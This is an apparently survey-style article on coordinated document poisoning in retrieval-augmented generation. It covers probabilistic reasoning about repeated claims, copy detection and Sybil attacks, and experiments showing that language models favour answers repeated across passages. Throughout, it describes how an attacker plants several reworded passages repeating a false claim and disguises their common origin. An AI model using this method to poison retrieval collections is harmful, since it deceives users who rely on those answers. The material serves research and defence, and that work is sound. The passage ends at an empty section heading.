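# Trust in Repeated Claims and Coordinated Document Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Generation

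## How a retrieval system answers, and why its passages disagree

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document collection and a language model uses them to answer a question. ChatGPT, Claude, Google Search and Bing all have features that work this way. Developers use RAG because a model's training stops at some date and covers obscure or private subjects poorly, whereas new documents can be added to the collection at any time.

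This openness also makes the system vulnerable to document poisoning, an attack in which someone adds text to the collection to change the answers. In a coordinated attack, the attacker plants several passages that repeat the same false claim, because language models tend to favour claims that several passages share. Honest passages also repeat and often contradict one another, so neither agreement nor disagreement alone is a sign of an attack.

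### One question through the pipeline

The question "When was Michael Jordan born?" has two correct answers: 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for Michael I. Jordan, a professor. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, used the question to illustrate RAMDocs, their test set of conflicting documents, and added a document giving a false third year, 1998.

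Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, because whole documents would soon fill the prompt (the text that the model receives). Wang and colleagues used passages of up to 100 words. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They started a new window every 256 tokens, so that neighbouring windows overlapped, and kept the window from each page that best matched the query. They had noticed that very short excerpts create apparent disagreements. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", Google's snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and only the full articles made clear that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history.

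An encoder, which is a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers (a vector), then processes every passage. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. When the question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the retriever, the component that ranks passages, computes a score for each passage *d* against the question *q*:

score(*q*, *d*) = sim(E(*q*), E(*d*))

Here E is the encoder and sim is a measure of similarity such as the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Suppose that vectors had only two numbers and that the question's vector were (0.6, 0.8). A passage at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a passage at (1.0, 0.0) would score 0.60. The retriever ranks every passage in the collection, sometimes millions of them, and returns the best *k*. These make up the retrieved set, or top-k, and *k* is often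 five. For the Jordan question the set might look like this, with made-up sources and scores:

| Rank | Score | Passage | Year of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | Encyclopedia entry on the basketball player | 1963 |
| 2 | 0.90 | Web page on the basketball player | 1998 |
| 3 | 0.88 | Newspaper profile of the basketball player | 1963 |
| 4 | 0.84 | University page on Michael I. Jordan | 1956 |
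| 5 | 0.79 | Article on the player's shoe brand | none |

The formula does not measure truth. A sentence with the year 1998 and one with 1963 are about the same man and the same fact, so their vectors are close together, and the false sentence can easily outrank a true one.

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into eight steps. In the last three, software joins the question and the retrieved passages into one prompt, passes it to the reader (the language model that writes the answer) and returns the reply. The reader's only evidence about a passage's origin is the text that comes with it. Cattan and colleagues supplied each result's web address, title and, where they had it, publication date. A bare system supplies none of these. A good reply based on the five passages above would give 1963 for the player and 1956 for the professor, and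 leave out 1998.

### When memory and passages conflict

The reader also has parametric memory, which is what it learned in training and can produce without any passage. Almost any large model has 1963 stored there. When a passage contradicts this memory, the reader usually follows the passage. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, describe a search engine that in May 2024 advised people to add glue to pizza sauce. The model was repeating a joke from a forum thread, although its training had given it better information.

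Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, measured the effect by putting one invented sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the invented answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Ignorance alone does not seem to explain this. Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly without the invented sentence, but even on the third of the questions with the best-known subjects, it gave the invented answer 98.7% of the time.

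Two changes to the set-up lowered these rates. When Claude had already given its own answer in an earlier turn, it switched to the invented one 85.1% of the time, and 71.7% for the best-known subjects. Telling Claude to use its own knowledge, and warning it that the document might contain errors, cut the rate to 7.6%, but the same instruction left DeepSeek V3 at 70.8%. The instruction would also make a poor general remedy, because a model that ignores passages also ignores the ones that would have corrected it. The test used short, assertive sentences and drew heavily on films and books, so the rates may differ on real web pages.

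How much a model relies on its memory rather than on the passages it is given depends on the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts that, for example, stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for Poland's capital. Rewording the question changed the share of answers Qwen3-14B gave from memory by as much as 95 percentage points. Replacing the one-line falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer. The second result matters more for poisoning because an attacker can write fluent passages at will.

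### Four causes of disagreement

Retrieved passages also often conflict with each other. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) reports that Google Search returned at least two different answers for about 25% of a set of unambiguous questions, with an average of 2.47 distinct answers in those cases. How a system should handle a conflict depends on its cause. Cattan and colleagues classify conflicts on this basis, but they group honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods together as misinformation. An analysis of poisoning needs to separate the two.

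The simplest reason passages disagree is that one contains an honest mistake. One page in Cattan and colleagues' data dated the release of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* to May 30, 2017. The season began on April 4 and ended on May 30, so the page's author probably confused the two dates. *WikiContradict* (2024) gathers 253 test cases from contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had identified. When a source is mistaken, the system should drop it and answer from the reliable ones, without presenting the mistake as a rival view.

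Some passages disagree because the facts changed after they were written. The number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage changes over time, for example, and Cattan and colleagues found pages giving 35, 37 and 38. The system should give the newest figure, and it may mention that older ones exist. A model's parametric memory also goes out of date. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that Argentina were men's football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match needs a retrieved passage to name the current champions.

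A retrieval system's answer should leave out both honest errors and planted falsehoods, such as 1998 in the Jordan example. Unlike someone who makes a mistake, an attacker chooses the wording, the number of copies and the question the copies will turn up for.

The remaining cause lies in the question. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) defines a question as ambiguous if it has valid answers that cannot all hold under a single reading, and gives the example "capital of Georgia", which is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state. Under this definition a request for advice on organising a desk is not ambiguous, because all the good answers are compatible. For an ambiguous question the system should give every correct answer and attach each to the right person or place. (Cattan and colleagues have a further category for contested opinions, such as whether humans are fundamentally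 good, where they want a neutral summary of the views. Those questions have no agreed answer for an attacker to falsify.)

Counting passages cannot always distinguish two of these causes. In the table above, 1956 and 1998 each appear in one passage out of five, but only 1956 belongs in the answer. Only the content shows this, because the passage with 1956 describes a different man, while the passage with 1998 describes the same man as the two passages with 1963. A rule that keeps only the most frequent answer discards both 1956 and 1998, so it loses a correct date along with the wrong one.

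Models are only moderately good at handling conflicts between passages. In Cattan and colleagues' tests with an ordinary RAG prompt, between 59% and 68% of answers, depending on the model, handled the conflict in the way its cause required. Telling the model the correct cause added 24 percentage points on average, so much of the difficulty lies in recognising the cause. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on recognising the cause alone. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the correct category for 70.0% of 406 queries. Eleven decision models, which return probabilities over fixed options instead of writing text, were correct for between 50.0% and 67.0%.

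We can learn almost nothing about planted falsehoods from these scores, because only 5 of the 458 queries in Cattan and colleagues' data involved misinformation of any kind. Four of those were in Khatri and colleagues' test portion, and every system did badly on them. Cattan and colleagues suggest there were so few because search engines rank misleading pages below the top ten. They also chose queries that were likely to produce conflict, so the causes of conflict in their data don't occur in the same proportions as in ordinary searches.

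### What the attacker can do

From here on, the attacker can add text to the collection but cannot change the retriever, the reader or the user's question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumptions for its attack, which plants a handful of passages for each question. Its attacker chooses the question and the false answer in advance (for instance, "Tim Cook" as the chief executive of OpenAI), cannot see the texts already in the collection, and cannot send queries to the reader. The paper considers both an attacker who has the retriever's internal parameters, as anyone does when a system uses a published retriever, and an attacker who lacks them.

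An attacker can easily get text into a collection drawn from the web, because anyone can put up a site. Wikipedia is open to editing, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of its documents. To add text to a company's private collection, the attacker would have to be an insider.

Papers define attacker labels differently, which makes some results hard to compare. Zou and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who cannot query the system, while Arzanipour and colleagues use it for one who can send questions and read the replies, and so can practise the attack.

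*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) surveys other attacks on RAG. An attacker may tamper with the training of the retriever or the reader so that a trigger phrase sets off bad behaviour, or may plant a passage that contains an instruction to the model, which is called prompt injection. A passage giving 1998 as Jordan's year of birth, by contrast, contains no instruction. It serves as evidence, and a reader that answers 1998 is working as designed, because it is meant to answer from the passages.

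### Two measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Clean accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly when nobody has planted documents.

Suppose an attacker targets 100 questions. The system retrieves planted passages for 80 of them and gives the attacker's answer to 60 of those 80. The ASR is 60% over all attacked questions, which measures the whole system. It is 60/80 = 75% over the questions for which a planted passage was retrieved, which measures how the reader handles planted passages. Zou and colleagues count all target questions. The system did not necessarily answer the other 40 questions correctly, since it may have refused some of them or given a different wrong answer.

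Now let the same 100 questions go through four systems, with and without planted passages. The numbers are again made up.

| System | ASR, all attacked questions | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60% | 70% |
| Refuses every question | 0% | 0% |
| Ignores passages, answers from memory | 2% | 45% |
| Removes suspicious passages | 15% | 67% |

The system that never answers has the best attack success rate (ASR). The system that answers from memory does nearly as well, but it doesn't use the document collection, which defeats the purpose of having one. The system with no defence has the best clean accuracy. Most people would pick the system in the last row, but the reason is clear only when both columns are considered together.

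Pham and Tran found this trade-off in real systems. They tested the same questions with correct and incorrect supplied facts, and scored each method by correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, counting refusals as zero. On Qwen3.5-35B, an open Chinese model, methods that followed the supplied facts or left the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. Astute RAG, a method that starts from the model's own memory, scored 40 with right facts and −8 with wrong ones. The facts came from a knowledge graph, a database of linked statements, so the scores may differ for web passages.

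If π is the share of cases in which the supplied facts are right, a fixed method's average score is

*S*(π) = π·*S*(right) + (1 − π)·*S*(wrong)

which is a straight line in π. With round figures of 70 and −60 for a method that follows the passages, the line is 130π − 60. For Astute RAG it is 48π − 8. The two cross at π = 52/82, or about 0.63. Above that, following the passages pays, and below it the cautious method does better. An operator might estimate π for ordinary traffic, but the estimate will not hold for a question that an attacker has picked, because on that question the attacker has driven π down on purpose.

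Clean accuracy also leaves some errors unmeasured because of the choice of test questions. If every question has exactly one correct answer, a defence that deletes all minority answers loses no points, even though it would drop the professor's 1956 every time.

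## When agreement between sources is evidence

A system that keeps the majority answer assumes that three passages are better evidence than two, but that depends on where the passages came from. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a witness is right 70% of the time. If a second, equally reliable witness independently gives the same answer, the chance that they are right rises to 84%, because both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong only 9% of the time. If the second witness just repeats the first, the chance stays at 70%.

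Corroboration is the support that two or more passages give to one claim. Passages that trace back to one author or source have a common origin, and together they count as one piece of evidence. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines, both of which spread across many web sources. Anyone who checked either story by counting the pages that repeated it would have believed it.

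### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result on majorities in 1785. If a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and each member independently has the same probability *p*, above one half, of voting for the right answer, then a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. At *p* = 0.7, all three members of a group of three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The majority in a group of five is right 83.7% of the time.

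The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each vote has a 70% chance of being correct, a few votes can come out wrong by luck, but over many votes the share of correct ones settles near 70%, so the majority is right. If *p*, the chance that each vote is correct, is below one half, adding members makes a wrong majority more likely.

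Condorcet's theorem gives the chance of a correct majority before anyone has voted. A RAG system already has its passages and can see how they split, so it needs the chance that an answer is right given that split. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives it from Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. In terms of odds, the result is

odds for A after the votes = odds for A before × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*m*

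where *m* is the margin, the number of votes for A minus the number for B. Each vote for A multiplies the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 7/3 at *p* = 0.7, and each vote for B divides them by the same amount, so opposing votes cancel. Neither the size of the group nor the percentage in favour matters. In List's example, a vote of 507 to 493 is better evidence than a unanimous vote of 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 rather than 12.

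The odds form also shows how much a close vote should lower confidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when the split is 8 to 6.

In a RAG system, the prior odds could come from the reader's parametric memory. If that memory made B four times as likely as A, a vote of 3 to 2 for A would bring the odds of A over B to 1/4 × 7/3 = 7/12, and B would still be the better answer.

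### Three passages against two

Suppose someone asks when a small bridge opened. Three retrieved passages give 1931 and two give 1934. The reader knows nothing about the bridge, so the two dates start with even odds, and each independent passage is right with probability 0.7. If all five passages are independent, 1931 leads by one passage and the odds in its favor are 7 to 3.

Now suppose that the three passages for A all copied one web page, whose author was also right with probability 0.7. A then has one independent source and B has two, so the margin is minus one and the odds for A are 3 to 7. The passages may have the same text in both cases, but the best answer changes from A to B.

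In practice nobody knows whether the three share an origin. Let *c* be the chance that they do, judged before reading which answers they give. To find the value of *c* at which A and B are equally likely, we need the probability of seeing this pattern of answers in each case:

| Origin of the three passages for A | Probability of the pattern if A is true | Probability if B is true | Odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|
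| Independent | 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.03087 | 0.3³ × 0.7² = 0.01323 | 7 to 3 |
| Copied from one honest source | 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063 | 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.147 | 3 to 7 |
| Planted, always false | 0 | 1 × 0.7² = 0.49 | 0 |

For innocent copying, the two answers are equally likely when

(1 − *c*) × 0.03087 + *c* × 0.063 = (1 − *c*) × 0.01323 + *c* × 0.147

which simplifies to (1 − *c*) × 0.01764 = *c* × 0.084. Dividing gives *c*/(1 − *c*) = 0.21, so *c* = 0.21/1.21, or about 17%. If the chance of a common origin is higher than that, the system should prefer the answer with fewer passages.

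The break-even point is 17% rather than 50% because agreement is itself a sign of copying. Copies always agree, whereas three independent passages that are each right 70% of the time often don't. This pattern is about 4.8 times as likely if the three passages have a common origin as if they are independent (0.21/0.0441), which raises the probability of a common origin from 17% to 50%.

Planted passages lower the threshold much further. An honest source that others copy is still right 70% of the time, but an attacker's passages, by assumption, always state a falsehood. If A were true, the attacker would have planted B, so the pattern could not have arisen this way. The equation becomes

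(1 − *c*) × 0.03087 = (1 − *c*) × 0.01323 + *c* × 0.49

and hence *c*/(1 − *c*) = 0.01764/0.49 = 0.036, which gives *c* ≈ 3.5%. A chance of about one in 29 that the three passages are planted is enough to cancel their majority.

These figures assume that there are only two possible answers, that the two passages for B are honest and independent of each other, that copies repeat their source exactly, and that a passage is equally likely to be right whichever answer is true. List shows that when this last assumption fails, the total number of votes matters as well as the margin. The figures also change with *p*. With *q* = 1 − *p*, the break-even value of *c*/(1 − *c*) is *pq* for innocent copying and *q*²(*p* − *q*) for planting. At *p* = 0.9, the thresholds for *c* fall to about 8.3% and 0.8%. More reliable sources make the majority easier to overturn here, because two honest passages are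 then both wrong only 1% of the time, so their disagreement with the other three is stronger evidence against the majority.

An estimate of *c* from ordinary questions will not hold for a question that an attacker has targeted. The same is true of π, the share of cases in which the supplied facts are right.

### Dependence without copying

Passages can also share an error when their writers have not read one another's work. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider jurors who vote separately after seeing the same evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the hair will mislead all of them. Adding jurors averages out mistakes in interpreting the evidence, but misleading evidence remains misleading however many jurors see it. The chance of a correct verdict therefore approaches, but does not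 exceed, the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Similarly, if a hundred newspapers accurately repeat one news agency's story, their reports are correct only if the agency's story is.

Most real cases fall between full independence and pure copying. *Odds Law* (2026) converts *n* correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten independent ones, and five passages with a correlation of 0.5 would count as 1.7. The equivalent number is chosen to match how widely the share of votes varies, so it is at best a rough guide to accuracy. The paper also proves that correlation only slows a majority's progress towards the truth, as long as the shared influence never makes voters wrong more often than right. That condition fails when an attacker writes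 several passages, because the shared influence makes all of them wrong.

Language models' errors are also correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models provided about as much evidence as two independent judges. It compared the panel with a simulated one whose members made the same kinds of errors independently. The simulation accounted for some items being hard for every judge, so the gap between the two panels measures the remaining dependence. Asking several models to check a claim may therefore add less evidence than their number suggests.

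People also tend to miss it when sources share an origin. *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022), a review, reports that readers find five articles citing one source about as credible as five articles citing five different sources, even when researchers tell them to pay attention to the sources.

However, the view that a copy never adds evidence is too strong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues against the philosopher Alvin Goldman that the principle behind this view is not true in general. An editor who checks a report before reprinting it, and would have dropped it if the check had failed, adds some evidence by reprinting it. The 3 to 7 odds above apply to copies made without such a check.

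### Finding copies by their shared mistakes

Database researchers faced this problem before RAG existed, when they merged conflicting records from many websites. They call the task of deciding which values are correct truth discovery. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, developed a way to detect copying from the data alone. Their example has five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists:

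| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google |
| 2 | Berkeley | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | AT&T | Google |
| 3 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| 4 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| 5 | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |

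Source 1 is correct on every entry. Sources 4 and 5 copied source 3, and source 5 added an error of its own. A simple majority vote gives the wrong answer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy.

Shared false values are much stronger evidence of copying than shared true values. Sources 1 and 2 agree three times, always on a true value. Sources 3 and 4 agree on everything, including three false values. Independent sources often agree on the truth because there is only one, but they seldom make the same mistake when many are possible. With the settings that Dong and colleagues used on real data (100 possible false values, an error rate of 20%, and copiers that copy 80% of their entries), each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false value multiplies them by about 400, and each disagreement divides them by five.

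Finding the copiers and finding the false values each depend on the other, so the algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two until the answers settle. A probable copier's vote then counts for less. If three sources agree and each pair has a 40% chance of being linked by copying, their votes add up to 2.08 instead of 3. Discounting copiers corrects Dewitt and Halevy in the example, and giving more weight to accurate sources corrects Carey as well.

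Dong and colleagues tested the method on real data, an existing set of 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, and compared its answers for 100 books with the authors named on the covers. Majority voting was right for 71% of the books, discounting copies raised this to 83%, and the full method reached 89%. On flight data, *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) found that discounting copies removed about half of majority voting's mistakes. The method worked less well on stock data, where similar numbers led it to flag more honest sources as copiers.

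Dong and colleagues also simulated falsification by starting with 25 sources and adding new ones that all gave the same false value. When the new sources copied all their other entries from one leader, even 1,000 of them could not change a single value. When they copied only half of those entries and filled in the rest at random, six were enough to change one. Four were enough when the leader's other entries were all correct and the new sources copied 80% of them, although changing five values at once then took more than 700.

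These results suggest why the method is hard to apply to document poisoning. It compares two sources' claims about many things, but a planted passage may make only one relevant claim. With a single question, there are no earlier mistakes to compare, and it is disputed whether the shared answer is false. A good record would not show that the sources are independent either. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the method fails when sources copy from a good source, since they then share few mistakes.

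### One party posing as many

The same problem arises in computer security when a system relies on several machines to check one another. Peer-to-peer systems, which spread work over many strangers' computers, often store a file on several machines so that no single dishonest owner can destroy it. This protection fails if one person controls all the machines under different names. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) named this attack and proved that a system without a trusted authority to certify identities can rule it out only under unrealistic conditions.

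His argument considers the ways a stranger might prove that they are a separate party. A system can make every identity solve a computing puzzle within a time limit, but an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. If the tests do not all take place at once, a single machine can pass them one after another under any number of names. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones also fails, because an attacker with enough accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of others.

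In *SybilGuard*, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) write that such an attacker can "out vote" the honest users. Their defence uses the social network among users' identities, which is information from outside the votes.

Coordinated poisoning is a Sybil attack on the model that reads the retrieved text, using many passages instead of many machines. It is easier to carry out because a basic RAG system treats two passages as independent sources without checking, and writing another passage takes almost no effort. Checking that passages come from different web addresses helps only a little, since one person can register many sites. A grading prompt in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) therefore groups citations by their "evidence root", so that two websites reprinting one press release count as a single source.

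Passages can be grouped this way only if they reveal where their information came from. An honest article may credit a news agency, but a summary of it may leave the credit out. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that agents reading a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the reports. It warns that as reports are summarised and passed on, their agreement can become easier to see than their common source. An attacker can hide the common source by writing each passage as if its author had investigated independently. The odds depend on the number of independent origins, which the text of five passages may not be enough to determine.

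## How models come to favour the answer that is repeated

When retrieved passages disagree, a language model usually gives the answer that more of them support. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 established this pattern but could not separate the effect of the number of sources from that of the amount of text. A 2026 experiment did so and found that the amount of text matters far more. It is less clear how models acquire this tendency and whether the usual ways of training reader models strengthen it.

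### Early evidence that models follow the majority

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, first asked eight models a set of questions without any passages. Each model answered and wrote a paragraph of background to support its answer. The researchers then had ChatGPT write a coherent passage in favour of a different answer. If a model named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, for instance, ChatGPT made up evidence for Jeff Dean. The researchers discarded questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own paragraph, because its memory of the fact was not firm.

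They then showed the models different mixtures of passages for and against the original answer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which four of the models kept that answer, leaving out cases where they chose "uncertain".

| Model | 0 for, 2 against | 1 for, 2 against | 1 for, 1 against | 2 for, 2 against | 2 for, 1 against | 2 for, 0 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 99.8 |
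| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.0 | 99.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6 | 34.6 | 58.4 | 65.1 | 83.7 | 91.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0 | 21.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 72.9 | 96.0 |

ChatGPT kept its original answer 30.0% of the time when one passage supported it and two opposed it, and 86.2% of the time when two supported it and one opposed it. By the odds calculation in the bridge example, a reader would shift by this much if it treated each passage as an independent witness who is right about 79% of the time. This comparison is rough because the percentages are averages over thousands of questions. But ChatGPT wrote all the opposing passages from the same instructions, so two of them were closer to one witness than to two.

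Parametric memory also affected the results. GPT-4 kept its original answer half the time even when the passages were two to one against it. Seven of the eight models kept their original answer more often with two passages on each side than with one on each side, although the margin was zero in both cases. Passage order mattered too. With one passage on each side, Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last, while GPT-4's rate hardly changed with the order.

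Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, found the same tendency and called it majority rule. They gave Llama 2 7B between 5 and 20 passages and varied the ratio of truthful to misleading ones from 2:0 to 0:2. The model tended to give whichever answer appeared more often. When truthful and misleading passages were equally common, all eight models lost accuracy. The share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply fell from 72% to 61% for ChatGPT, and from 71% to 42% for FLAN-UL2, an open model from Google.

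A single false passage usually doesn't change a model's answer, but it does so often enough to matter. In *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024), Park and Lee took questions that models had answered correctly from five retrieved passages and inserted one passage with a false answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, between 12% and 33% of the answers switched to the false one, depending on the model. They also told the models to report any contradiction between passages, and no model reported more than 36% of the contradictions in that set.

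These models are now old, but newer ones are still easy to mislead. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models that answered at least 98.6% of questions correctly from clean passages. False or contradictory passages lowered their accuracy by between 10 and 71 percentage points. Knowing more did not reliably protect models. A model that scored 4.5 points higher than another without retrieval could be 45 points less robust when the passages were corrupted.

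### Copies or sources

In all of these experiments, an extra passage adds text and also looks like an extra source, so we cannot tell which of the two changes the answer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) varied text and sources separately. They tested 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

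To prevent models from relying on parametric memory, the researchers used 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, each described in a table. They made altered versions of each table that differed in one entry, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters. One researcher checked the alternatives by hand and removed implausible ones. This produced 7,440 pairs of tables that contradict each other on a single point, with nothing in the content to show which is right.

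The model sees both tables and a question about the disputed entry, with the two values as options A and B. The researchers read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the two letters and rescale them to add up to one. They do this once with no sources on the tables (prompt *C*) and once with a source named on each (prompt *C*′). The source preference is the difference:

SP = P(A | *C*′) − P(A | *C*)

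Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 52% when neither table has a source. If that rises to 70% when table A is attributed to a government agency and table B to a social media account, the source preference is 18 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference the model had for the value itself. Schuster and colleagues also showed every pair in both orders, because models favour some positions over others, and averaged the results over all pairs.

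The sources were fictional too. All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Most ranked government agencies highest, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. A ranking of invented sources does not measure accuracy, but it provides a baseline. If a model normally favours the government agency, the researchers can measure how much extra support the social media answer needs to overturn that preference.

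They added support in three ways and measured how far each moved the source preference from its value with one table on each side:

| Support for the social media answer | Tables | Accounts | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate tables, each from a different account | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| One table that names both accounts | 1 | 2 | 6.17 |
| Two separate tables from the same account | 2 | 1 | 30.04 |

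The models responded much more to how often a table appeared than to how many accounts it came from. Repeating one account's table produced nearly nine tenths of the shift produced by tables from two different accounts, and it was enough to make all 13 models favour the social media answer. When a single table named both accounts, the models still favoured the government agency's answer. If the models had been counting sources, a second account would have had the same effect whether it was named on the first table or on its own, and a second table from the same account would have had no effect.

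A second account can reasonably have little effect, since two accounts that post identical tables may well have a common origin. But repeating a table adds no evidence at all, so the 30-point shift it causes is a mistake. In at least one model, the effect of repetition also outweighs any preference for reliable sources. Gemma 3 4B favoured the government agency over the social media account by only 3.4 points, while repeating a table moved it by 33.2. Models mostly favoured an unattributed table that appeared twice over an attributed one that appeared once, and the effect of repetition was even stronger when neither answer had a source.

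There are some limits to what this says about real retrieval systems. The repeated tables were exact copies, which software could simply delete, whereas an attacker can reword each passage. The models had to pick an option immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and they might do better with it. But Xie and colleagues' passages were separate texts in ordinary prose, and their models also moved towards the answer with more of them, so the tendency does not seem to depend on exact copies. (Schuster and colleagues also tried prompts and further training as remedies, which "Training models to count independent sources" covers.)

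### Where the habit may come from

Models may learn from their training data which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) call this the consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis in *Formality is Favored*. A feature is any recognisable property of a text, such as a newspaper style, poor spelling or the name of a source. Under this hypothesis, if texts with some feature usually agree with other texts, the model gives more weight to new claims that come with that feature.

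The researchers first tested which styles of text a model already favoured. They trained Llama 2 7B further on biographies of fictional people, in which texts in different styles gave contradictory facts about the same person, and then compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the competing facts. When a newspaper-style text contradicted a novel-style one, the model gave the newspaper version the higher probability for 63.9% of test statements. It favoured correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones 59.5% of the time. A model with no preference would score 50%.

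To find out whether agreement could cause such preferences, they needed features that the model had never met. They invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, and began each text with the name of one of them. The training data then covered two sets of people:

- For people in the evidence set, the model saw one text from a group A newspaper and a contradictory one from group B. It also saw *m* texts with no named source that agreed with A, and *n* that agreed with B.
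- For people in the test set, it saw only the two contradictory texts, one from each group.

Neither answer has a majority for the people in the test set, so any preference there must come from what the model learned about the newspapers from the evidence set. When *m* and *n* were equal, the model showed almost no preference. As the ratio of *m* to *n* rose towards 9 to 1, it increasingly favoured the facts from group A. The same happened when every text cited the same newspaper and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000, so the model was not just memorising a list of names.

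Li and colleagues also removed the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels by training it with equal support for both styles, and reversed the preference with support of 9 to 1 for novels.

This is good evidence that a majority in the training data can create a preference. However, it comes from further training on synthetic biographies, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the experiment for pretraining, the initial training on very large amounts of text. The hypothesis also explains Schuster and colleagues' ranking of sources better than it explains the effect of copies. If newspapers and government agencies mostly agree with other texts, a model would learn to favour them. But the second copy of a table has the same features as the first, so the hypothesis does not explain why it would strengthen the model's preference.

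The effect of the copies may have a simpler explanation. Models learn to predict the next word, and in most documents a name that has appeared twice is more likely to appear again than one that has appeared once. A model could apply this pattern to retrieved passages without estimating how reliable any source is. That would fit the small effect of adding a second name to an existing table, but Schuster and colleagues did not test this explanation.

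Contradictions in the training data do not seem to make a model more cautious about the passages it is given either. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, continued the pretraining of several models on mixtures of true and conflicting claims, in ratios of 2:1, 1:1 and 2:3. The models then answered fewer questions correctly from memory, and even at 2:1 Mistral 7B's share of correct answers fell by 37.6%. But when a correct passage preceded the question, the models answered from it as well as before. Qwen1.5-4B followed false passages just as readily, giving their answer about 98% of the time.

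### Training a reader to recognise altered passages

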